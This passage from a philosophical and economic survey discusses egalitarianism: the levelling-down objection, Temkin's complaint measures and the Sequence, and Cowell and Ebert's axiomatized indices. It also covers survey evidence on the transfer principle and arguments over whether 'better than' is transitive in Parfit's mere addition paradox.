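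Even those who share Parfit's judgment can't immediately conclude that inequality is never bad in itself. Huemer, following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, warns against inferring that a factor never matters from one case where it doesn't. If you promise to return a book to someone and then learn that he stole it from a library, your promise may carry no weight, but promises usually do. Similarly, the gap in (2, 1) might not count against it when the alternative is (1, 1), but might count when the alternative is (1.5, 1.5). An egalitarian who takes this position avoids the objection but has to give up the internal aspects view of equality, because the badness of the gap now depends on the alternative.

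Other people avoid the objection by becoming prioritarians. Levelling down benefits nobody, so a prioritarian sees nothing good in it. Temkin, drawing on an argument of Ingmar Persson's, replies that prioritarians also reject the spirit of the Slogan. Suppose we can give one unit of welfare to a person at 9 or to a person at 2. Prioritarians think the outcome is better if the person at 2 gets it, although the benefit is the same size either way. They therefore accept that the size of the benefits to people doesn't fully determine how much an outcome improves. Temkin admits he isn't completely sure what to make of this argument. A prioritarian can accept all of it and keep the Slogan itself, because she never calls a change an improvement unless someone benefits.

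### Inequality as bad for the worse-off

Temkin and his critics mostly agree that levelling down is good for nobody. In *The size of inequality and its badness*, Rabinowicz questions whether egalitarians have to concede this. The inequality between two people might be personally bad, meaning bad for the worse-off one, or impersonally bad, meaning that it makes the outcome worse but need not be bad for either person. He argues that the personal interpretation is internally consistent and that, contrary to what Temkin thinks, egalitarians can accept it even if they reject the Slogan.

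Rejecting the Slogan means holding that at least one thing is bad without being bad for anyone, such as the good fortune of the sinners in a world without saints. It doesn't logically follow that inequality is also bad in this way.

Temkin does mention the personal interpretation, but as a way of saving the Slogan. If the Slogan's defenders can insist that injustice is always bad for someone, egalitarians can insist that inequality is too. This would preserve the Slogan but stop it from supporting the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians who don't care about saving the Slogan can still find this view attractive, because it also answers Parfit's version of the objection. If the gap in (2, 1) is bad for the person at 1, levelling down removes something that is bad for her.

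The view can be consistent even though it implies that a gap in welfare widens itself. A person's welfare level should include everything that is good or bad for her. If it is bad for her to be below someone else, her level drops, which widens the gap and makes her even worse off. But the gap need not grow without limit. Suppose that two people would be at 10 and 5 if the inequality itself had no effect on their welfare, and that each unit of the gap lowers the worse-off person's level by a tenth of a unit. The gap of 5 lowers her level by 0.5, which widens the gap to 5.5 and raises her total loss to 0.55. The gap settles at about 5.56, with her at about 4.44.

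The bigger problem is that her level now includes the badness of the inequality. If we lower the other person to 5, she rises from 4.44 to 5, so this isn't strictly levelling down. And since the total welfare in (10, 4.44) already reflects the harm the inequality does to her, we would count that harm twice if we subtracted something more for it. Concern about inequality would then just be part of concern about welfare. Temkin could respond, as he did to Broome, that egalitarians object to her being worse off than someone else through no fault of her own, and that she still is even after we have fully counted the harm.

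Whether inequality can lower a person's welfare at all depends on what welfare is. Temkin considers three theories:

- If only conscious experiences matter, inequality harms nobody in Parfit's Divided World, whose two halves have never heard of each other.
- If welfare consists in getting what we want, inequality is bad for people who deeply want equality. But some of them may be rich, and some poor people may not care, so the harm would not always fall on the worse-off person.
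- If some things are good or bad for us whatever we feel or want, being worse off than others through no fault of our own might be one of the bad things.

The third theory fits the personal interpretation best. Temkin points out, however, that it is an open question what belongs on such a list.

### Combining gaps by person or by pair

Rabinowicz also claims that the two interpretations call for different ways of moving from comparisons between pairs of people to a judgment about the whole outcome. If inequality is bad for the worse-off, it is natural to gather each person's disadvantages, decide how bad they are for her, and then combine the results for different people. If it is impersonally bad, the inequality within a pair has no special connection to either member, so we can combine the pairs directly.

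In a simple version, let d stand for the gap between two people. The two procedures are then:

Personal: for each person, add up her gaps d to everyone above her, apply a function f to the total, and add the results.

Impersonal: for each unequal pair, apply a function g to d, and add the results.

The outcomes (10, 10, 1) and (10, 1, 1) each contain two unequal pairs, with one person at 10 and the other at 1. But in (10, 10, 1) the same person is worse off in both pairs, while in (10, 1, 1) a different person is worse off in each.

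| How the gaps combine | (10, 10, 1) | (10, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add all the gaps | 18 | 18 |
| Square each gap, then add | 162 | 162 |
| Add each person's gaps, square her total, then add | 324 | 162 |
| Take the largest gap | 9 | 9 |
| Take the largest personal total | 18 | 9 |

If we add up the gaps, grouping them by person first makes no difference. Grouping matters only if two disadvantages of the same size are more or less than twice as bad for a person as one. If we square each person's total, two are four times as bad as one. Someone could also think that being below a second person adds less than being below the first, in which case (10, 1, 1) would be worse than (10, 10, 1).

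### The orderings of the Sequence

In the Sequence for ten people, the first and last outcomes also contain the same unequal pairs. A measure based only on those pairs therefore ranks the two outcomes equally, whether it uses the sum of the gaps, their average or the largest gap. To judge that the Sequence gets "better and better" or "worse and worse", we need information that the unequal pairs don't contain.

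Temkin's Sequence has a thousand people. Arrhenius describes it as starting with one person who has 999 person-based complaints and ending with 999 people who have one each. If we square each person's number of complaints and add the results, the first outcome scores 998,001 and the last scores 999.

A single personal measure can produce all three orderings. Suppose that being 9 units below m other people is 9 × mᵖ bad for a person, where p determines how much the number of people above her matters. At p = 0 only the size of the gap matters, which in the Sequence gives the same result as measuring complaints against the best-off person. At p = 1 each person above her counts equally, as when we measure complaints against everyone better off. The table gives the totals for one, five and nine worse-off people out of ten.

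| Value of p | One worse off | Five worse off | Nine worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 45 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 11.2 | 52.9 | 81 |
| 1 | 81 | 225 | 81 |
| 2 | 729 | 1,125 | 81 |
| 6 | 4,782,969 | 703,125 | 81 |

Over the whole Sequence, the outcomes get steadily worse if p is below about 0.17 and steadily better if it is above about 5.9. Between those values, they get worse and then better. So an egalitarian who feels drawn to all three orderings might have one idea about inequality rather than three, and just be unsure how much worse it is for someone to be below many people than below one. This makes the disagreement simpler than Temkin suggests, at least in the Sequence, but only for someone willing to group gaps by person.

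The Gini coefficient breaks the tie in a different way. It adds up the gaps between pairs, but it also divides by the mean. The result is about 0.29 for (10, 10, 1) and 0.5 for (10, 1, 1), because the mean falls from 7 to 4. If we change the lower level in the Sequence from 1 to 0, the coefficient is exactly 0.1 when one person in ten is worse off, 0.5 when five are and 0.9 when nine are, so it gives the "worse and worse" ordering without referring to complaints.

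However, dividing by the mean can't give us "better and better". The mean falls throughout the Sequence, so the last outcome always scores higher than the first. The Gini coefficient also ranks the last outcome as more unequal for a different reason from Temkin's. On his reasoning, it is worse because more people are below the best-off person, whereas its Gini coefficient is higher because the same gaps are larger relative to the average.

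### Are complaints out of place?

The form of Temkin's complaint measures suits the personal interpretation, so Rabinowicz objects that they "seem out of place" for someone who, like Temkin, thinks the badness of inequality is impersonal. If being below nine people is not bad for a person, why should nine gaps count for more when she is at the lower end of all of them?

The charge doesn't affect the simplest measure, which adds complaints against all those better off, because we can also read that measure as a sum over pairs. But we can't generally read the other eight complaint measures this way. If Temkin had to give them up, the remaining measure would support "worse, then better", and he would lose much of his evidence that inequality is complex. He could still defend "better and better" by appealing to how gratuitous the inequality seems, because that reason doesn't depend on complaints.

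One possible defense is that we can have impersonal reasons for grouping gaps by person. Suppose we assign each gap to the better-off person instead, square each person's total advantage and add the squares. Then (10, 1, 1) scores 324 and (10, 10, 1) scores 162. This measure might appeal to someone who thinks it especially bad for one person to be far better off than everyone else, even if she doesn't think it is bad for the person at the top. So the form of a measure doesn't prove that it is about what is bad for people.

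Temkin could similarly say that singling out one person is bad, whether or not it is bad for her. But he describes the person in the first outcome of the Sequence as bearing the whole burden of the inequality. It is hard to explain this burden without saying that something is wrong from her point of view.

A better defense is that complaints measure unfairness, not harm. In *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), Temkin holds that inequality is bad "when, and because, it is unfair". Suppose a teacher marks one student's exam more harshly than everyone else's, but the student never finds out and the grade has no effect on her life. The teacher treats her unfairly without making her worse off. If a complaint is about unfairness to a person, it makes sense to ask how unfair her whole position is, and being below nine people may be much more unfair to her than being below one.

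This also fits Temkin's remark, in his reply to Broome, that our concerns about individuals "extend beyond concerns about how well they fare". And it fits McKerlie's description of the theory as treating inequality "as though it were a harm to an individual".

One difficulty with the defense is that the student has a complaint against her teacher, but nobody needs to have caused the inequality in the Divided World. Temkin thinks that inequality can be unfair anyway, and gives the example of some people being blind while others are not. People who think that only agents can be unfair will not accept this.

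Temkin's treatment of the saints raises the other difficulty. He doubts that the injustice harms them if they are unaware of it, and he also doubts that they are "suffering an injustice" at all. Yet he thinks people can have complaints about inequality whether or not they mind it. To be consistent, he should say that the saints have a complaint too, and deny only that the injustice makes their lives go worse.

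On balance, Rabinowicz's charge succeeds if inequality must be either bad for the worse-off or bad without wronging or harming anyone. Temkin can avoid it by saying inequality is unfair to the worse-off, but that makes his view much less impersonal than he suggests. On that view, complaints would also have to explain why inequality is bad, not just help us measure it. McKerlie suspects this may give them more explanatory power than Temkin wants.

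### Persson's alternative

In 2003, Persson proposed a measure based on what people can claim instead of what harms them. He argues that inequality is bad in itself when it is unjust. On his view, it is unjust when the worse-off do not deserve to be worse off, are entitled to more than they have, and have not chosen their position. He holds that just equality has no positive value of its own and is good only in that it lacks this injustice.

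For Persson, an unjust inequality is worse the more people are below the average, "and/or" the larger the transfer each of them can claim, or would need, from the better-off to reach it. In the Sequence for ten people, the number below the average is 1, then 5, then 9, while the amount each can claim is 8.1, then 4.5, then 0.9. The Sequence therefore gets steadily worse if only the number of people matters, and steadily better if only the size of each claim matters. If we multiply the two, the totals are 8.1, 22.5 and 8.1, so it gets worse and then better. Persson's "and/or" is thus compatible with each of Temkin's three conflicting orderings.

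Persson's approach explains why the amounts belong to particular people, since every claim is somebody's. But it has the same drawback as measuring complaints against the average. In (1, 10, 10, 11), the two people at 10 can claim nothing from the person at 11. Persson could reply that they already have more than an equal share of the total. That is a good reason not to transfer anything to them, but it doesn't show that the gap between 10 and 11 is fair.

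## Axioms and questionnaires for complaint measures, 2002 to 2004

Economists took up Temkin's account of complaints at about the time Rabinowicz and Persson were questioning its basis. Frank Cowell and Udo Ebert asked which formulas fit the idea that inequality is made up of complaints, and Kurt Devooght asked whether ordinary judgments about incomes follow any of Temkin's measures. They didn't ask whether a complaint is about harm, unfairness or a claim to a larger share. The London School of Economics released both studies as working papers in early 2002.

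### From axioms to a family of indices

Cowell and Ebert concentrate on complaints against the best-off person. They list the incomes in a fixed population from lowest to highest, write T(x) for the inequality of a distribution x, and require T to satisfy six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in incomes never make T jump |
| Monotonicity | T falls whenever anyone below the top gains |
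| Independence | If two distributions have the same T and the same top income, and the person at a given rank has the same income in both, changing her income equally in both keeps T equal |
| Linear homogeneity | T(λx) = λT(x): doubling all incomes doubles T |
| Translation invariance | T(x + κ) = T(x): adding the same sum to every income leaves T unchanged |
| Normalization | T(0, …, 0, 1) = 1 |

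Because the index is linearly homogeneous and translation invariant, it measures absolute differences instead of ratios. We can therefore apply it to welfare without a true zero.

Cowell and Ebert prove that, in a population of more than three people, only one family of indices satisfies all six axioms:

T(x) = [Σ wₖ (xₙ − xₖ)^ε]^(1/ε)

Here xₙ is the highest income, and the sum runs over everyone else. Each rank has a positive weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1. If several people can share the top income, ε must be greater than zero. The axioms don't determine the weights or ε, so users of the index have to choose them, and the choice can express ethical views.

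The formula also applies to the three-person distribution (1, 5, 10), with weights of 0.75 for the poorest person and 0.25 for the middle one, as in an illustration of Cowell's. Their complaints are 9 and 5, so if ε is 1, the index is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8. The next table varies ε and compares two other distributions.

| ε | (1, 5, 10) | (1, 10, 10) | (1, 1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.80 | 0.51 | 9 |
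| 1 | 8 | 6.75 | 9 |
| 2 | 8.19 | 7.79 | 9 |
| Very large | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When ε is very large, only the poorest person's complaint counts, and the index is the distance between top and bottom. When ε is close to zero, the inequality in (1, 10, 10) almost disappears, although one person is 9 units below two others. Cowell and Ebert think this could suit someone who objects mainly to a single person standing out at the top, but anyone moved by Temkin's thought of a single victim will find it absurd.

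### What the axioms assume

Independence limits how other people's levels can affect the importance of one person's complaint. Suppose an index gives (1, 4, 7, 10) and (2, 4, 4, 10) the same score, and the second-poorest person drops from 4 to 3 in each. The axiom requires the scores to remain equal. An egalitarian might object that in (2, 4, 4, 10) she falls behind someone who was level with her, whereas in (1, 4, 7, 10) the third-poorest person was already ahead of her.

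Other people's levels can still affect how much a complaint counts, because they determine the rank of the person who has it. With the weights in the example and ε at 1, a complaint of 5 adds 1.25 to the index if it belongs to the middle person and 3.75 if it belongs to the poorest. So independence differs from Rabinowicz's claim that the gap between two people depends only on their own levels. Someone can accept that claim and still think a complaint matters less, or more, when others also have large complaints.

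In the Sequence, every index in the family with ε above zero gives the "worse and worse" ordering. This follows from monotonicity and continuity alone. If we gradually raise one of several people at the lower level to the higher level, inequality must fall all the way, so the outcome with fewer worse-off people is always less unequal. Anyone who thinks that the Sequence gets worse and then better has to reject monotonicity.

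There is a good reason to reject monotonicity. If the third person in (1, 1, 9, 10) rises to 10, her complaint against the best-off person disappears. But she also moves farther from the two people at 1, so the sum of the gaps between people rises from 35 to 36. Under monotonicity, only the complaint she loses matters. For the same reason, the absolute Gini coefficient, which depends on all the gaps, can't belong to this family. The axioms therefore don't independently support measuring complaints against the best-off person, since monotonicity already reflects that choice.

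Cowell and Ebert also distinguish two kinds of transfer. A transfer from the richest person to anyone else always reduces T, as long as she remains the richest, but a transfer between two people who both have complaints may not. If one unit moves from the middle person to the poorest in (1, 5, 10), the complaints change from 9 and 5 to 8 and 6. With equal weights, T stays at 7 if ε is 1, but rises from about 6.85 to 6.96 if ε is 0.5. Every such transfer reduces T only if either ε is above 1 and poorer people's weights are at least as large as richer people's, or ε is exactly 1 and poorer people's weights are strictly larger.

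For indices that meet this condition, Cowell and Ebert derive an ordering that doesn't require a choice of weights. We add up the complaints from largest to smallest, keeping a running total. If one distribution's running total is never below another's, no index in this class ranks the first as less unequal. For (1, 5, 10) the totals are 9 and 14, and for (3, 3, 10) they are 7 and 14, so (1, 5, 10) is more unequal. For (2, 2, 10) they are 8 and 16, so its comparison with (1, 5, 10) depends on the index. If ε is 1 and the poorest person's weight is 0.9, (1, 5, 10) scores 8.6 and (2, 2, 10) scores 8. If her weight is 0.6, the scores are 7.4 and 8. Like the Lorenz ordering, this one is transitive but incomplete.

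### Complaints, deprivation and poverty

Cowell and Ebert extend the family to complaints against all those better off by replacing the top income with the average income of everyone ranked above the person. Oddly, this formula can give people with the same income different complaints. In (1, 1, 10), one of the two people at 1 has to be ranked first. Her complaint is 4.5, because the other two incomes average 5.5, while the complaint of the person ranked second is 9.

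Suitable weights fix this. If ε is 1 and each weight is proportional to the number of people ranked higher, the two contribute 3 each, and the index is 6. In general, these weights make the index equal to the sum of all the gaps divided by the number of distinct pairs, which is the average Rabinowicz proposed as a measure of the degree of inequality. Measures based on complaints and measures based on pairs can therefore give the same number.

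The formulas also resemble older measures of poverty and relative deprivation. A poverty gap is a person's distance below a fixed poverty line. Cowell takes his version of relative deprivation from Shlomo Yitzhaki. It is the sum of a person's distances from everyone above her, divided by the size of the population. The next table compares complaints, poverty gaps and relative deprivation for (1, 5, 10), with a poverty line of 6.

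| Person's income | Poverty gap | Relative deprivation | Complaint against the best-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.33 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cowell shows that similar axioms lead to measures of poverty, deprivation and complaint, and that the running total of complaints has an exact counterpart for poverty gaps. The main difference is the reference point. If the richest person gains 10 units, poverty gaps stay the same but everyone else's deprivation and complaints increase. If everyone gains 10 units, poverty disappears but deprivation and complaints remain.

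Similar formulas can measure different things. Economists usually treat relative deprivation as something people feel, whereas a Temkin complaint exists whether or not anyone minds. In *Un índice discreto sensible a la desigualdad*, Zamudio Sánchez, Jiménez Machorro and colleagues (2024) build another index from distances to the top, on the assumption that these distances have the greatest effect on the well-being of people lower down. That assumption is close to the view that inequality is bad for the worse-off, but Temkin can use the same distances without accepting that view.

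### The index and its price

Cowell and Ebert recognize that Temkin wants to know which outcome is better, not just which is more unequal. They therefore put the index, T, into a simple welfare function, W = X − φT, where X is total income and φ is the amount of income that would compensate for one unit of inequality. For two people, T is the gap between their incomes. If φ is 1, W equals twice the lower income, so only the poorer person's income affects it. If φ is 2, levelling (1, 2) down to (1, 1) raises W from 1 to 2, although nobody gains.

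This function can also accommodate Temkin's view that inequality matters more at low levels. Because of translation invariance, (1, 10) and (100, 109) have the same T. Cowell and Ebert suggest that φ could be lower in a richer society, so that the same inequality would worsen the outcome less. T then measures the size of the inequality, and φ converts it into badness. But T isn't purely descriptive, since we may already have chosen the weights and ε for ethical reasons.

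Cowell and Ebert take no position on which intuitions about inequality are right. They cite the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who thinks that moral philosophy can clarify and systematize our intuitions but cannot prescribe norms. An axiomatization suits this aim because someone who likes an index can use it to see that she has accepted monotonicity, though not to decide whether she should.

### Devooght's students

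Devooght tested the nine complaint measures on students, using a questionnaire method that Yoram Amiel and Cowell had pioneered. He found in both the numerical and verbal answers that a considerable majority "might be influenced" by the ideas behind measuring complaints against the average and giving larger complaints extra weight.

This result is awkward for Temkin's theory, because when complaints are measured against the average, people above it have no complaint even if others are better off than they are. Perhaps students think of the average as the equal share that everyone could have had. If so, they may be judging how far people fall short of a fair share, as Persson does, rather than how they compare with each person above them.

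"Might be influenced" is appropriately cautious, since different measures often agree. In one of Amiel and Cowell's standard questions, the incomes (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) become (3, 5, 9, 20, 29). This change reduces inequality on all nine complaint measures, so a student who says inequality fell could be using any or none of them.

A majority for one measure also doesn't refute Temkin's claim that inequality is complex. A student forced to choose between two distributions may give the answer that one idea supports while still finding others persuasive, and the choice would not show this.

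Devooght also asked about the Sequence, and according to the abstract of his working paper, the answers support a poll result of Temkin's. Bosmans (2006) notes in *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion* that Temkin gives reasons for a fourth pattern besides the three orderings, in which inequality stays constant throughout the Sequence. According to Bosmans, however, many people in a study by Amiel and Cowell chose a fifth, U-shaped pattern, in which inequality falls as the two groups become more equal in size and then rises again. The economist Gary Fields defends this pattern by arguing that a small group of rich people forms an elite and a small group of poor people is isolated. Bosmans proves that inequality in such a series first rises and then falls according to almost all standard indices, including the Gini coefficient.

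None of the nine complaint measures produces a U by itself, but two of them added together can. In the Sequence for ten people, adding complaints against the best-off person gives 9, 45 and 81 when one, five and nine people are worse off. If we instead raise each person's complaint against all those better off to the sixth power, add the results, and rescale the totals so that the first is 81, we get 81, about 12 and almost 0. The two scores add up to 90, 57 and 81. The popularity of the U may therefore be better evidence for Temkin's claim that several ideas influence us than a majority for any single measure would be.

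### Later surveys of transfers

Much of the later research has tested the transfer principle, under which any transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided that their positions don't reverse. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) summarizes five student surveys that used a common set of questions. The table gives the lowest and highest shares, across the five surveys, of students who thought the distribution was more unequal before the transfer than after it.

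| Original distribution | After the transfer | Students who found the original more unequal |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) | (3, 5, 9, 20, 29) | 54–80% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10, 30) | (10, 10, 10, 20, 20) | 54–77% |
| (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) | (2, 6, 9, 20, 29) | 47–71% |
| (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) | (2, 6, 8, 20, 30) | 33–58% |

The richest person gives up income in the first three rows but not in the last. In every survey, fewer students agreed with the principle for the last row than for any other. Cowell and Ebert's two kinds of transfer fit this pattern well. The sum of complaints against the best-off person falls in the first three rows and stays at 84 in the last. The measure that Devooght's students favored fits less well, because it implies that inequality falls in the last row too. But with squaring as the extra weight, the score falls only from about 210 to 204, and some students may have thought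 this too small to count.

Aymeric and Magdalou put similar questions to 1,028 people in France in January 2021. The sample was broadly representative but had too few people with little education. In each question, respondents judged which of two distributions was less unequal among five people who differed only in income. They accepted the transfer principle in 38 percent of cases. When the transfer involved neither the richest nor the poorest person in the required way, 32 percent of answers accepted the principle, 22 percent rejected it and 46 percent were neutral.

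Some of these answers reflect confusion. When the survey asked people to compare unequal distributions with one in which everyone had the same income, they answered correctly only 62 percent of the time. Among the 448 people who made no mistakes on these questions, acceptance of the principle rose to 52 percent. It reached 67 percent for transfers from the richest person to the poorest, but remained below 40 percent for transfers that met neither of the survey's conditions about solidarity among the rich and among the poor.

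Aymeric and Magdalou mention Temkin's complaints as one possible reason for doubting the principle. In their example, (1, 2, 5, 6) becomes (1, 3, 4, 6), and the poorest person is left behind by someone who was close to her. But her complaint doesn't grow on any of Temkin's three accounts. Measured against everyone better off, for example, it is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 before the transfer and 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 afterward. To explain why her position seems worse, we would have to say that falling behind someone close to her matters more than catching up with someone far above. That is a different idea about complaints, and the survey responses may reflect it.

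### More unequal or worse?

These questions ask which distribution is more or less unequal, but respondents may answer by deciding which seems fairer. Keeping total income fixed prevents them from choosing the richer society. But it doesn't separate the size of inequality from its badness, because a person who thinks inequality is bad will usually give the same answer when asked which distribution is more unequal and which inequality is worse. Aymeric and Magdalou even use the answers to estimate social welfare functions. They find that the median respondent's weights are close to those the Gini coefficient uses, although many individuals' weights are not.

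A question about size alone can still be useful. Economics and Poverty's *student views on inequality* describes a class survey that asks whether (2, 4, 6) has more inequality than (1, 2, 3). Students can answer without saying whether inequality is bad. Someone who measures absolute gaps will say yes, and someone who measures ratios will say the two distributions are equally unequal.

In other surveys, researchers ask people directly how much inequality matters. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimates people's aversion to inequality in well-being, which is closer than income to what Temkin and Rabinowicz discuss. Its index of aversion is 0.49 for people who give money to charity and 0.36 for others, and happier people are less averse than unhappy ones. Such people could agree about how far apart two levels of well-being are and differ only about how much the distance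 matters.

To test whether people distinguish the size of an inequality from its badness, researchers would have to ask the same respondents about both. They could start with (1, 10, 10) and (4, 4, 13), which have the same total and the same gaps between people (0, 9 and 9). If respondents said that the two contain equally much inequality but that the inequality in (1, 10, 10) is worse, they would be separating badness from size. However, they might only be concerned about the person at 1, who is worse off than anyone in (4, 4, 13). Raising everyone in (1, 10, 10) by 3 would make the lowest levels equal, but the totals would then be 30 and 21. With three people and these gaps, no pair of different distributions can have both the same total and the same lowest level, so a survey would need to ask about several pairs.

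## The argument against transitivity tested, 2005 to the present

Temkin's argument from equality against transitivity depends on the premise about mere addition, which is that the gap in A+ counts against it when the alternative is B but not when the alternative is A. We can check whether any of the usual measures of inequality supports this premise by taking A as (10, 10), A+ as (10, 10, 4, 4) and B as (8, 8, 8, 8).

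### What the measures imply

Everyone in A is at the same level, and so is everyone in B. Both therefore score zero on every measure in the table, while A+ does not.

| Measure | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gaps | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Average gap, distinct pairs | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of the squared gaps | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| Sum of the gaps between square roots | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
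| Largest complaint against all those better off | 0 | 12 | 0 |

On each measure, A+ is worse than A with respect to inequality, and worse than B by the same amount. The same is true of any measure that gives each outcome a single score, with zero for perfect equality and a higher score for any inequality, and every such measure ranks outcomes transitively. An egalitarian who uses one to measure the badness of inequality must therefore count the gap in A+ against it in both comparisons, which is a reason to doubt Parfit's judgment that A+ is not worse than A.

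However, inequality may not be what overturns that judgment. Suppose we give each outcome a welfare score and subtract something for its inequality. A and B contain no inequality, so they lose nothing, and if A is better than B, A must have the higher welfare score. The same four people exist in A+ and B and have more welfare in total in B, so B's welfare score should be at least as high as A+'s. A's welfare score is therefore also higher than A+'s, which makes A+ worse than A before we subtract anything for inequality.

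The simplest solution to the paradox was that A+ is worse than A because of its inequality. But with fixed scores, whatever makes B worse than A already makes A+ worse than A. Inequality makes the difference only if A+ has a higher welfare score than B, perhaps because B lacks some of the best things in life.

Someone who wants to keep the judgment about A and A+ can instead give up the judgment that A is better than B. If the welfare score is total welfare, A scores 20, A+ scores 28 and B scores 32. Subtracting a tenth of the sum of the gaps lowers A+ to 25.6, so B is best and A is worst. This ranking is transitive, but the same reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

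### Two kinds of dependence

How bad a welfare gap is might depend on the other people in the same outcome or on the alternative outcome. When we judge inequality by a single number, only dependence on the alternative threatens transitivity. The table gives three measures of how bad the inequality in A+ is.

| Measure of badness | A+ compared with A | A+ compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gaps | 24 | 24 |
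| Sum of the gaps, divided by average welfare | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sum of the gaps, leaving out people who don't exist in the alternative | 0 | 24 |

In the middle row, how much each gap counts depends on everyone in A+, because everyone's level affects the average. If we added a very well-off person, the gap between 10 and 4 would count for less. But A+ has the same score whatever we compare it with, so the ranking is transitive. In the bottom row, the score of A+ changes with the alternative we compare it with.

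In *The size of inequality and its badness*, Rabinowicz claims that the size of the inequality between two people does not depend on other people's welfare. This claim can't refute Temkin's argument, because Temkin can agree that the gap between 10 and 4 is always 6 and say that only its badness varies with the alternative. In the bottom row, for example, the gaps add up to 24 in both comparisons but count for nothing in one of them. Temkin's argument wouldn't gain support if Rabinowicz were wrong, either, because a measure could make the size of a gap depend on the other people in the outcome and still give each outcome a single score.

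Similarly, if we rank the teams in a league by games won, each team's score depends on the other teams. But as Muñoz points out in *Sources of transitivity* (2022), a team's score doesn't change with the team we compare it to, so the ranking is transitive. Richard Kraut, reviewing Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2012), imagines a league of three teams. X always beats Y because of its pitching, Y always beats Z because of its batting, and Z always beats X because of its strategy. If we think that a different skill matters in each comparison, each team is better than one rival and worse than the other, but if we count wins, all three tie.

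Temkin's argument requires equality to work like the skills in Kraut's league. The measures in the first table work like the count of wins.

### Origins and alternatives

Parfit wrote both that the inequality in A+ is a bad feature and that it does not make A+ worse than A. Dancy considers four ways to make sense of this position:

- The inequality is bad, but we set it aside when we compare A+ with A.
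- The inequality is bad in itself, but the whole that contains it need not be worse by the same amount.
- The inequality is not bad, because of how it came about.
- The inequality is not bad, because the alternative is A.

The second reading comes from G. E. Moore, who thought that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In Dancy's illustration, a crime has a value of −5 and the pain of the punishment is another −5, but their combination adds 6, for a total of −4. The crime with its punishment is therefore slightly better than the crime alone. None of these numbers depends on what we compare the punishment with, so this reading preserves transitivity. The reading that appeals to how the inequality came about preserves it too. But neither solves the paradox, because no transitive ranking can fit all three of Parfit's judgments.

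Dancy thinks Temkin repeatedly confuses an outcome's origins with its alternatives. On the internal aspects view, only an outcome's internal features matter, and Temkin takes this to exclude its history and the identities of the people in it. Dancy objects that this treats an outcome like a single frame of a film. Whether someone has a right to her possessions, for example, depends on what happened earlier. We can take that history into account and still give the whole course of events a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

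The objection works well against Temkin's example in which the worst-off groups die of old age. If we evaluate the whole history, including the lives of the people who died, we can avoid the absurd result that their deaths are an improvement.

Dancy's treatment of utility is less convincing. Temkin's principle was that we can improve an outcome in terms of utility only by benefiting people already in it. Dancy takes it to be about people becoming happier or unhappier over time. On this reading, the principle doesn't apply to A, A+ and B, because they are alternatives rather than stages in one history. However, we often judge whether a choice benefits someone by asking how well off she would otherwise have been, and these are the comparisons that threaten transitivity.

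Dancy accepts that alternatives can sometimes matter. The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed the Empty Quarter of Arabia by camel, and wrote that the journey would have been a stunt if he could have done it by car. Dancy finds this attitude rational, because whether something is a stunt depends on whether there was a much easier way to do it. But this example is about an achievement, and it is harder to see why alternatives should affect how bad a gap is between two groups who have never heard of each other.

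Dancy concludes that Temkin has given no good reason to abandon the internal aspects view, although someone else might. We can therefore keep transitivity and rank A+ below A.

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Weber challenged the premise about mere addition, arguing that equality is not essentially comparative. He compared inequality with slavery and racism, which can make one outcome more objectionable than another even if the first is worse for nobody. Suppose that the extra people in A+ were slaves whose lives were worth living and who would not otherwise exist. It would be strange to say that their slavery counts against A+ only when the alternative is an outcome in which they are free, and Weber sees no reason to treat inequality differently.

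One difference is that slavery wrongs people, while nobody in A+ has wronged anyone. But a telic egalitarian can't easily rely on this difference, because she already thinks inequality can be bad when nobody is responsible for it.

### Temkin's argument without equality

In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Temkin no longer needed the premise about equality, because he relied mainly on other ideals and on sequences of gradually milder pains.

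Some philosophers, including Broome, think we can't give up transitivity because it is part of the meaning of "better than". Temkin allows that people can use the words that way, but he is interested in what we have most reason to rank higher from an impartial perspective, given everything relevant to the comparison. He argues that whether this relation is transitive depends on what goodness is like. His definition allows different factors to matter in different comparisons, but he still needs examples in which they do.

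One of his examples uses the Narrow Person-Affecting View, on which people whose existence depends on our choice are harmed only if they could have been better off. Ten billion people are at level 1,000 and can settle another ten billion on a second planet. The table shows three of the possible results, here called P, Q and R.

| Outcome | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,100 | 800 |
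| Q | 800 | 1,100 (the same people as in P) |
| R | 800 | 1,100 (different people) |

On this view, P and Q are equally good, since the same two groups exist in both and only trade places. Q and R are also equally good, because the original people are at 800 in both and none of the new people could have been better off in the other outcome. But P is better than R, because the original people are 300 units better off in P, and the new people in P lose nothing, since they don't exist in R. Transitivity, however, implies that P is as good as R, since P is as good as Q and Q is as good as R.

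Inequality plays no part in this argument. Each of the three outcomes has ten billion people at 1,100 and ten billion at 800, so any measure based only on welfare levels gives them the same score. To answer Temkin, someone who convinces him that inequality always counts in the same way must therefore also reject the Narrow Person-Affecting View or explain why it doesn't threaten transitivity.

### Holding the alternatives fixed

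Handfield argues that if an outcome's value depends on the available alternatives, a claim that A is better than B is incomplete until we say what those alternatives are. We should then test transitivity while keeping the set of alternatives the same. Temkin's judgments about A, A+ and B each concern a different pair, so they don't meet this condition. They leave open how the outcomes compare when all three are available.

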